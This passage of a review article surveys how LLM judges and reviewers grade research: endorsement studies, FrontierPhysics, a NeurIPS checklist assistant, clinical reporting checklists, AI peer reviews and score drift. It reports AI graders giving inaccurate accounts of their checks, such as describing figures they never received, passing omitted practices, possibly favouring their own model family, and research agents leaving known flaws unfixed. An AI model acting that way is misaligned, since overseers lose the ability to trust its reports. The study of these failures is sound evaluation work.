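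Most readers will check only a few issues, and the rest may persuade them by looking well supported. The quality check confirms that an issue cites a number or a file, and it can test whether quotations come from real files, but not whether the evidence supports the criticism. A mistaken issue with a real line number would pass, and could look as convincing as a correct one.

Two studies asked people to assess a judge's reasons directly. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), Shi, Ma and colleagues tested DualGraph, a system that searches the web and writes long reports. Five people with research experience saw an LLM judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and marked each one reasonable or unreasonable. They marked 97.5% of them reasonable, and all five approved on 88.6% of the criteria.

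The five readers seem to agree with the judge almost perfectly, but they hardly ever objected to the same score. Their 1,270 answers included 32 objections, which fell on 29 different criteria, close to the 30 or so expected if they had objected at random. A majority can have rejected the judge's score on at most one of the 254 criteria. Either the judge made almost no mistakes, or the readers approved most scores without finding the mistakes that were there. Adding some deliberately wrong scores would have shown which explanation was right.

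Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *From Intention to Implementation*, reported a much less favourable result for the judge of BioResearcher, a system that designs biomedical experiments. Three experts checked GPT-4o's verdicts and reasons on 18 experimental plans for factual accuracy and sound logic. A majority of the experts accepted 80.4% of its assessments on average, ranging from 91.1% for whether a plan was complete to 71.3% for whether its steps were correct.

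The experts agreed closely about correctness, with a kappa of 0.95, so the low figure of 71.3% probably reflects real mistakes by the judge. The experts may have rejected so much more than DualGraph's readers did because they were specialists, because they had to check facts instead of deciding whether an answer was reasonable, or because GPT-4o is an older model.

The table compares these endorsement studies with two blind comparisons.

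| Judge | What people did | Result | Can it show what the judge missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGraph's LLM judge | Decided whether scores and reasons were reasonable | 97.5% reasonable | No |
| BioResearcher's LLM judge | Checked verdicts and reasons for accuracy | 80.4% accurate | Mostly not |
| MechEvalAgent | Graded the same projects independently | 82.5% agreement | Yes |
| AutoResearchEval's agent judge | Labelled the same runs independently | 92.1% agreement, kappa 0.75 | Yes |

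The judges had different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them, but they do show that endorsement doesn't always produce a higher number than blind grading. The difference in the last column is more important. AutoResearchEval's judge missed about 19% of the failures that the experts found, and asking the experts to approve its reports would not have revealed this. Endorsement is still useful for checking whether the reported faults are real, particularly if each reader has to open the cited file before answering.

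### FrontierPhysics: programmed checks and a choice of judges

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) relies less on a judge's opinion because a program checks the main numerical results first. Its 56 tasks come from the research of the 42 physicists who created them. In one, the agent must find the laser setting at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered to an ordered state. The agent submits its numbers and a paper, and the program compares the numbers with reference values that the agent can't see.

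An agent judge, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, then reads the paper, log and files and grades them with a rubric written by the physicist who created the task. Some items are "blockers", which the project must pass. The judge scores the rest 0, 1 or 2. If the program's checks and all the blockers pass, the final score is the weighted average of these scores, rescaled to 0–100. Otherwise the final score is zero, so good writing can't make up for a wrong answer.

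Claude Opus 5.5 did best out of 22 models. It passed the programmed checks in 77 of its 168 runs, but only 46 of those also passed the blockers, so the judge failed 31 runs that had produced the right numbers. That could be a useful safeguard against right answers reached by bad reasoning, but it makes the judge's accuracy very important.

You and colleagues had physicists examine all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at one of its settings. The physicists found that nine had been wrongly marked as failures. They attributed one of these errors to the agent judge misapplying the rubric and classed the other eight as false failures. Only 25 runs had passed. If those passes were all correct, 34 runs deserved to pass, and the grading had wrongly rejected 26% of them. You and colleagues then corrected faulty tasks and regraded or repeated the affected runs.

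The physicists also found independent support for one of AutoResearchEval's main patterns. They attributed 48% of GPT-6 Astra's failures at least partly to a lack of rigorous reasoning. In a typical case, an agent checked its answer with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the answer, so the check could never reveal the mistake.

In another test, the judge graded the physicists' own papers or manuscripts on 33 tasks and gave them an average of 96.2%. This shows that the rubrics don't reject good work by the physicists who wrote them. It is weaker evidence that the rubrics would be fair to a good paper with a different approach, since the physicists wrote them with their own research in mind.

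To see whether the choice of judge mattered, You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade runs from the first round. It made the same pass-or-fail decision as GPT-5.6 Sol on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but was more lenient towards runs by Claude models. Earlier results from MLR-Bench had suggested the same problem.

The regrading can't fully establish whether the Claude judge scores Claude too generously or the GPT judge scores it too harshly. The judges' close agreement on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the GPT judge did not unusually favour its own family. Favouritism towards a judge's own family can't explain Opus 5.5's first place either, because the official scores came from the GPT judge. The programmed checks limit the effect of any leniency, because neither judge could override them when a run's numbers were wrong.

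AutoResearchEval has no such limit on most of its tasks, and its judge, Opus 5, graded two other Claude models. Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures, 1,396 across its 100 runs. GLM-5.2, from another developer, had 1,410, and Sonnet 5 had 1,481. These totals show no obvious favouritism, but they don't rule it out, since GLM-5.2 might have done clearly better than both Claude models under a different judge. Regrading a sample of the runs with a model from another family would be a cheap way to check.

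## Reporting checklists at NeurIPS and in clinical research

A reporting checklist sets out the information a paper should include, such as how many people dropped out of a trial or what hardware an experiment needed. Authors often fill it in themselves. The 2024 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had 15 questions. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. Medicine has similar lists, including CONSORT for randomised trials and TRIPOD+AI for models that predict patients' outcomes.

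A "yes" on most of these items means the paper contains some information, not that the research is sound. In its handbook, NeurIPS describes the checklist as outlining "communication requirements". In the invented spelling project, the researcher could truthfully answer "yes" to questions about error bars, training details and shared code, even if near-copies of training reviews in the test set made the main claim false. A few items do concern soundness, such as one on whether proofs are complete and correct.

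Medical researchers use separate tools to test soundness. They use a risk-of-bias tool to judge whether the way a trial was designed or run could have distorted its results. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that a language model answered 83.2% of one tool's narrow questions correctly but was less accurate on the broader judgements.

Good reporting is also a poor guide to whether a result will replicate. In *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 40 papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate, and predict the outcome for each. It was right for only 14. Replication had partly succeeded for 23 of the papers, so answering "partial success" every time would have been more accurate, but the model predicted full success for 21 of those 23. Opritoiu suspects that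 it mistook a professional presentation for working code.

### The NeurIPS 2024 trial

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) describes an LLM judge that NeurIPS authors could use to check their checklist answers before submitting. For each question, GPT-4 received the authors' answer and justification, the NeurIPS guidelines and the paper's text. It wrote suggestions and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The tool showed authors a 1 as "no significant concerns" and anything lower as "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

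The assistant received 234 submissions covering 184 different papers, about 1% of the 17,491 papers that the conference received. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, gives the conference total. Of the 65 authors who completed a survey afterwards, 46 found the assistant useful and 46 planned to change their paper or checklist. Before trying it, 59 of the 65 had expected it to be useful.

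Authors who answered this survey had started with much the same expectations as those who didn't. This is only partly reassuring, because a bad experience could have made authors less likely to respond.

Most of the changes authors described were to the checklist rather than the paper. Fourteen authors planned to improve their justifications, six to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two to correct a wrong answer. Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of these they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length.

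The assistant's verdict improved on 13% of the items with a new justification and got worse on 5%. But when authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, the verdict still changed 19% of the time. Some of those authors may have edited the paper, but a better verdict after a revision is still weak evidence of a better answer. Goldberg and colleagues also found that untrue justifications could pass the assistant's check even when the paper stayed the same.

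Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 complained that the assistant was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. Many authors said it had asked for things already in the paper. It also mistook a thought experiment for a real one, and in another case it assumed that a study had human participants because of a discussion of "interpretability".

These numbers aren't error rates, because the survey didn't cover individual items and no independent person graded the same checklists. Authors understandably found the assistant strict, since it gave every submission "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and gave more than half of them that rating on 12 or more. NeurIPS concluded that such an assistant can help authors but should probably not replace human review. That seems right, since the trial mainly measured whether authors liked the advice.

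### Three clinical reports and 28 items

*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem, a grader more lenient than a person. The paper's system, CARIS, plans a clinical study, extracts patient data, trains prediction models and writes a report, while people review and correct its work. It produced three reports, on readmission to intensive care, kidney injury after surgery, and progression from prediabetes to diabetes.

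Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and one human evaluator graded each report on 28 yes-or-no items based on TRIPOD+AI. Claude's scores averaged 96% and the human's averaged 82%. They consistently disagreed on three items.

One was novelty, where Claude often accepted a well-structured method as a new contribution while the human wanted clearer originality. Novelty is a strange item for a reporting checklist, because a grader can't judge it without knowing the earlier work.

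Claude and the human also disagreed about the availability of code. Claude accepted "available upon request", but the human required a public repository. They applied different standards to the same text, so rewording the item as "The code is in a public repository" would probably settle it.

The third was figures, where Claude often overlooked problems such as missing references and inaccurate descriptions. These are the clearest errors of the three, and better wording wouldn't fix them if the model can't reliably compare an image with the text.

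The 14-point gap therefore reflects different standards as well as mistakes. It is also hard to reconcile with the reported kappa of 0.70. If both averages cover all 84 answers, kappa could be at most about 0.4, even if the human had also failed every item that Claude failed. Kim and colleagues may have calculated the averages on some other basis.

The study used one human evaluator and three reports from one system, so it can't show how lenient LLM judges usually are. Claude Sonnet also ran CARIS, and its instructions for writing the reports included the TRIPOD+AI guideline. Reports written to that guideline will probably have something under every heading, and Claude may have graded its own writing too leniently.

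### Human annotation at TU Delft

Three bachelor's theses from TU Delft, a Dutch university, compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators on the NeurIPS checklist in June 2026. The students used about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers annotated by five people. For the main comparison, they removed the authors' own checklists so that the model had to find the answers in the papers.

Simeonova (2026), in *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, found an average accuracy of 85% and an average kappa of 0.58. But accuracy varied a lot between items, as Opritoiu found on 76 papers and Wielinga (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, found on the full set:

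| Does the paper give or discuss... | Accuracy | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental settings | 96% | Opritoiu |
| Computing resources | 80% | Opritoiu |
| Access to data and code | 79% | Opritoiu |
| Broader impacts on society | about 65% | Wielinga |
| Licences for existing data and code | 47% | Wielinga |

Many of the errors were false fails. The model often answered "no" on broader impacts because a paper had no section with that title, although the annotators had found a discussion spread through the text. Details of licences and hardware were sometimes in supplementary files or code repositories, which only the annotators could open.

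The annotators often disagreed about broader impacts, so the model's low accuracy on that item may partly reflect an uncertain standard. Such disagreement doesn't explain the model's result on licences, where the annotators agreed closely.

The model may also have had few chances to make a false pass on these papers. NeurIPS had accepted all of them, and their authors had already worked through the checklist, so much of the required information was probably there. A lenient grader would seem more accurate on these papers than on unfinished drafts.

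### Confirming that something is missing

In the 2026 preprint *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*, Kniffert, Kathoefer and colleagues had language models check life-science papers for ten responsible research practices. The models wrongly passed papers that did not report a practice more often than they wrongly failed papers that did, which Kniffert and colleagues call an "affirmative bias".

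Overall accuracy was 90% for the language model and 86% for a single human reviewer, but the model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the practice. Kniffert and colleagues developed the prompts on 37 papers and tested them on another 15. According to a comment on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, one figure seems to combine the two sets of papers, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. The comment also describes the affirmative bias as a critical finding.

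As in the earlier comparisons, high overall accuracy can hide missed flaws. A grader that recognises 78 of 80 reported practices but wrongly marks 8 of 20 missing ones as reported is right 90% of the time, yet it overlooks 40% of the missing practices.

It is harder to confirm that a paper omits something than that it reports it, because a single passage can prove the report, while proving the omission means checking the whole paper, including its figures and appendices. A grader may also mistake a related sentence for the missing information. For example, a paper might say that the researchers divided mice into two groups without saying whether they did so at random, and a careless reader could take this as a report of randomisation.

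Requiring an exact quotation should help catch false passes, since a person can check it in seconds. A page number is less useful because someone still has to find the relevant sentence. But a genuine quotation may not support the verdict, as with the evidence in AutoResearchEval's reports. For example, quoting "available upon request" doesn't establish whether the code is available.

Opritoiu's prompts required a quotation for every "yes", but the model could quote the authors' checklist answers instead of the rest of the paper. In ten papers that still had their checklists, those answers claimed a link to code that didn't exist, and the model quoted the checklist in eight of them. A warning in capital letters not to rely on the authors' answers didn't stop the model from quoting them, although it reached the right verdict in 24 of 30 cases across the whole test. Only removing the checklist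 ensured that the model used the paper itself. Opritoiu reports no comparison with prompts without the quotation requirement, so it is unclear how much the requirement improved accuracy.

A grader that answers "no" to a checklist item can't prove it with a quotation, but it could list the sections and files it searched and quote the closest passage it found. This would at least show a person whether the grader had skipped the appendix or couldn't open the supplement.

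### Why some graders seem strict and others lenient

The complaints about strictness at NeurIPS are surprising beside these false passes, and beside MechEvalAgent's reluctance to fail projects. One possible explanation is that some models are stricter than others. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same prompt and the same 20 published trials:

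| Model | Average CONSORT score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% |

The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background and objectives. They disagreed much more about items such as participants lost after randomisation, where a grader has to decide how much detail is enough. No person graded these trials, so the scores don't show which model was most accurate.

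The choice of model can't fully explain the difference in scores. Kim and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on the published trials, and it gave CARIS's reports 96%. The two scores aren't directly comparable. Tsybulnik and colleagues gave half marks for partial reporting and none for items that didn't apply, which lowered their scores, while CARIS had a reporting guideline to follow. But the contrast suggests that a model's apparent strictness depends heavily on the task and the scoring rule.

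The NeurIPS assistant's prompt encouraged criticism by asking for suggestions for improvement, and "needs improvement" covered minor points as well as serious ones. In one published example, the assistant agreed that a paper contained no theory, then recommended outlining the assumptions behind its statistics. A grader that only had to decide whether "not applicable" was correct could have passed the item without recommending anything. Open-ended requests for criticism may also help explain why some free-form reviews by language models are harsh.

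The assistant also received no figures or linked files, and only the first 15,000 words of very long papers, so some of its requests for missing information were probably false fails. The people who called it too strict were judging criticism of their own work, whereas the annotators at TU Delft were grading other people's papers.

Developers could directly measure a grader's strictness and leniency using papers known to report everything on a checklist. They could delete one required detail, such as the hardware, from half of the papers and leave the rest intact. The grader's false-pass rate would be the share of deletions it misses, and its false-fail rate would be the share of intact papers it faults for omitting the same detail.

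## LLM reviews and human reviews of journal and conference papers

Language models also write full peer reviews, choosing what to criticise and often recommending whether to publish. Most studies of these reviews use human-written papers and no checklist. Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how good the reviews are. In one, AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure. In the other, models recommended major changes to most of the articles tested, all already published in leading journals, and often missed a flaw that the researcher had planted.

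### Reviews that former editors preferred

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before they go to a journal. Ten of the papers had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134 reviews. These reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

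In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the AI reviews against the human ones. It ranked each pair overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, weaknesses and sources, and scored each review from 0 to 10. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. This is a good precaution, since Norman and colleagues found that some judges favour one position.

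The AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area. GPT-5.5 ranked the reviews overall without the manuscript, so a confident but false criticism could have raised a review's ranking. But when it also had the manuscript, it still ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

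Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that three former journal editors judged ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30 (95% confidence interval about 69% to 96%, if the judgements were independent). The sample is small, but the editors' choices make it hard to dismiss the main result as an AI's preference for another AI's prose. Turner adds that the AI reviews kept their advantage among reviews of similar length, and when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Length was worth checking because people in the experiment with padded reviews gave higher ratings to reviews that contained useless text.

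The study compares advice to authors. RapidPeer tells reviewers in its guidelines not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, so the results don't show which reviewer would make better decisions about what to publish. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers. Ranking two reviews doesn't show what share of a paper's real errors either one found.

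Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 manuscripts at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, on 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

### Four models on 200 published articles

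In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection.

The share of harsh reviews from a single model ranged from 17.5% to 100%. The models at those two extremes wrote 235 of the harsh reviews, so the other two must have averaged 92.5%. Three of the four models therefore reviewed nearly every article harshly, while the fourth did so for only a minority.

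Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, suited to its field. The best model detected 60.5% of these flaws and the worst 17.0%.

Hamroun counts the harsh verdicts against the models because the articles had already passed editorial review. This is the weaker half of the argument, because publication doesn't prove that a paper is sound, and a reviewer can ask for major revision without claiming that the findings are false. Some of the models' criticisms may have been justified.

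The detection rates are better evidence, since Hamroun knew that each flaw was there. The spread of verdicts is also a problem, whichever model was right. A model that recommends major changes to all 200 articles can't help an editor choose between them. It would presumably recommend major changes to the flawed versions too, so a harsh verdict on a flawed paper doesn't mean that the model found the flaw.

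### How both results can hold

A review can be very useful and still miss the error that matters most. Suppose an AI and a human each review a paper on the invented spelling project, and the paper's main claim is false because the test set contains near-copies of training reviews. The AI reviewer asks for error bars, suggests a stronger baseline, corrects a mislabelled axis and recommends a test on hotel reviews. The human reviewer writes three vague sentences about motivation. An editor would rightly prefer the AI review, although neither reviewer notices the near-copies.

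Long lists of criticisms can also make a review more helpful and its verdict harsher. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared reviews of the same ICLR submissions by an older and a newer version of Claude Opus. After the reviews were rewritten to keep the technical points and remove the evaluative language, the newer model's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older model's listed 12. Another model checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer model's and 87% of the older model's. An author would therefore get about 22 supported points from the newer model and about 10 from the older one.

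Guo then removed the scores and recommendations from the original reviews and asked models to rate each paper from the criticisms alone. The newer model's criticisms led to acceptance 35 percentage points less often. The gap was still 24 points with the rewritten versions, so the content of the criticisms, and not just their tone, accounted for much of it. Almost any paper has 20 real weaknesses, and a reviewer who recommends a decision has to work out which ones are serious, even though an author may want to hear about all of them.

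Human reviewers miss planted flaws too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The flaws differed from Hamroun's, so the rates aren't comparable, but a model that finds 60% of planted flaws could still be a useful addition to human review. The LLM reviewers in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave inflated scores even though they failed to detect errors, and they described figures they had never received.

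*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is less favourable to AI on false criticisms. In it, 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, although their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. King and Worthington may have found a lower error rate for AI because they used a better model or studied different fields. They also compared error rates rather than numbers of errors, and a reviewer who makes many more criticisms can have a lower error rate and still make more mistakes.

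An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same as a second human (25.8%). But AI reviewers overlapped with each other much more than humans did (21.0% compared with 3.1%, on the study's measure of overlap between pairs). A second AI reviewer will therefore usually add fewer new points than a second person.

### One AI review for each of 22,977 papers

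The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave one clearly labelled AI review to every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. The organisers describe the trial in Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each, using credits donated by OpenAI. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

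The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check mathematics and could search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they had access to, whether human or AI, and the organisers received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated nine qualities on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of them. These are the differences that Biswas and colleagues report in the text, with a minus sign where the AI reviews did worse:

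| Quality | AI advantage |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty, significance and impact. Other complaints were about nitpicking and excessive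 length.

The survey is large, but respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews were by AI. Authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, equal to about 2.5% of the reviews the system wrote. Authors also gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they may be harsher on a human reviewer who can get their paper rejected than on an AI that gives no score. Consistent with this, the preference for AI was weaker among committee members.

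Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
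| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The gain suggests that low detection rates like Hamroun's depend partly on how the researcher sets up the review, and that asking about one aspect at a time helps. The system also lost some errors it had already found, as its significance stage caught 53% of the errors of that type but the final review included only 45%. The test counted only planted errors, so it didn't measure how many false criticisms came with the extra detections.

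### Giving the same paper the same score

Editors who use AI scores need to know whether a paper would get the same score if it were reviewed again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had language models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%.

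Voss regards 56.5% as a serious failure, but ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If a model gives each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, and the reviews are independent, the chance of ten identical scores is

$$0.945^{10} \approx 57\%$$

The same calculation for a model that gives the same score all ten times on 31% of papers gives about 89% per review. When scores did change, the changes were usually small. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Some models are much less consistent. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), which also repeated reviews ten times, scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

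People remember papers they have already reviewed, so the available human figures compare different reviewers rather than repeated reviews by the same person. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's initial rating and the average of the other two. By comparison, two runs of the same Claude Opus version ranked papers with a correlation of 0.87 or 0.94.

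Human decisions are also unstable. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) describes an experiment at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in which two groups reviewed the same papers. The results implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted if the process were repeated. Simulations for ICLR gave higher figures, falling from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. Reviewers' scores agree more by the end of the process, but *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) traces nearly all of that gain to changed ratings on accepted papers.

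Comparing a model's agreement with itself to people's agreement with each other favours the model. A model's ratings can also be consistent because it barely distinguishes between papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers in Guo's main sample a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings were no better than chance at telling which papers ICLR 2026 had accepted and which it had rejected. The models did better when Guo asked them for each paper's percentile among all submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol then ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 66% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 72% of the time.

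Switching models changes the verdicts much more than repeating a review does. The table shows the share of Guo's main sample that each model rated 3 or 4, the two ratings that favour acceptance.

| Reviewer | Rated for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
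| Human reviewers | 31% |

Anthropic released all five Opus versions between February and September 2026. Repeating the reviews with the oldest and newest versions moved only one paper each across the acceptance threshold. When the models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6's rose to 92%. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Claude Haiku rated 7% of 150 ICLR papers "weak accept" or higher, while Jev, which gives probabilities and writes no text, did so for 99% of the same papers.

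The models may still be good at ranking papers. On 99 submissions, Opus 5.5's percentiles had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.42. Guo has registered a larger test against the ICLR 2027 decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

### What carries over to AI-generated research

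Grades for AI-generated research probably also depend on the judge's model version. If a developer had graded one research agent with Opus 4.6 in February and a better one with Opus 5.5 in September, the better agent could easily have received a lower score. Developers can avoid this by keeping the judge fixed or regrading old projects whenever it changes. Narrow yes-or-no items should reduce this drift but may not remove it, since three models gave the same clinical trials very different scores on a reporting checklist. Repeating Guo's experiment with a checklist would show how much the checklist helps.

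The five stages of the AAAI system work a little like a checklist, because each directs the model to one kind of problem. The system's results on planted errors suggest that a grader should report what it finds at each stage instead of relying on a final summary, which may leave out a serious error.

King and Worthington's result applies less well to AI-generated research. It is good evidence that AI can give useful advice on a draft, which could help a research agent as much as a person if the agent acted on it. But the agents in AutoResearchEval usually left severe flaws in place after identifying them in their own reviews. Useful advice also doesn't show that the results are real. Reviewers can usually assume that somebody ran the experiments in a human-written paper, but they can't safely assume this about an AI-written one. LLM reviewers have accepted fabricated papers at high rates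 in tests, up to 82% in one that Liu and colleagues cite. A better-written review won't solve this if it is based on the paper alone. Access to logs and code helped a judge considerably in the audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah.

AI reviewers' poor judgement of significance matters less for grading coherence, reproducibility and generalisability, which don't depend on whether a finding is important. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) similarly found that a model's scores for correctness predicted which of 41 accounting papers would appear in the field's top three journals within two years, but its scores for originality and significance did not.

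Low agreement between human reviewers is a poor guide to how well people would agree on a checklist. A conference rating combines correctness with novelty, importance and taste, so two careful reviewers can find the same facts and still give different scores. In AutoResearchEval, experts agreed far more closely on specific failures than reviewers do on conference ratings. Disagreement among peer reviewers therefore doesn't excuse a low kappa for a research grader.

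Memorisation may distort tests on published papers more than the grading of new research. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it reported recognising, whereas Guo expected it to accept about five. An agent's newly finished project can't be in a model's training data, though the published result may well be if the project is a replication.
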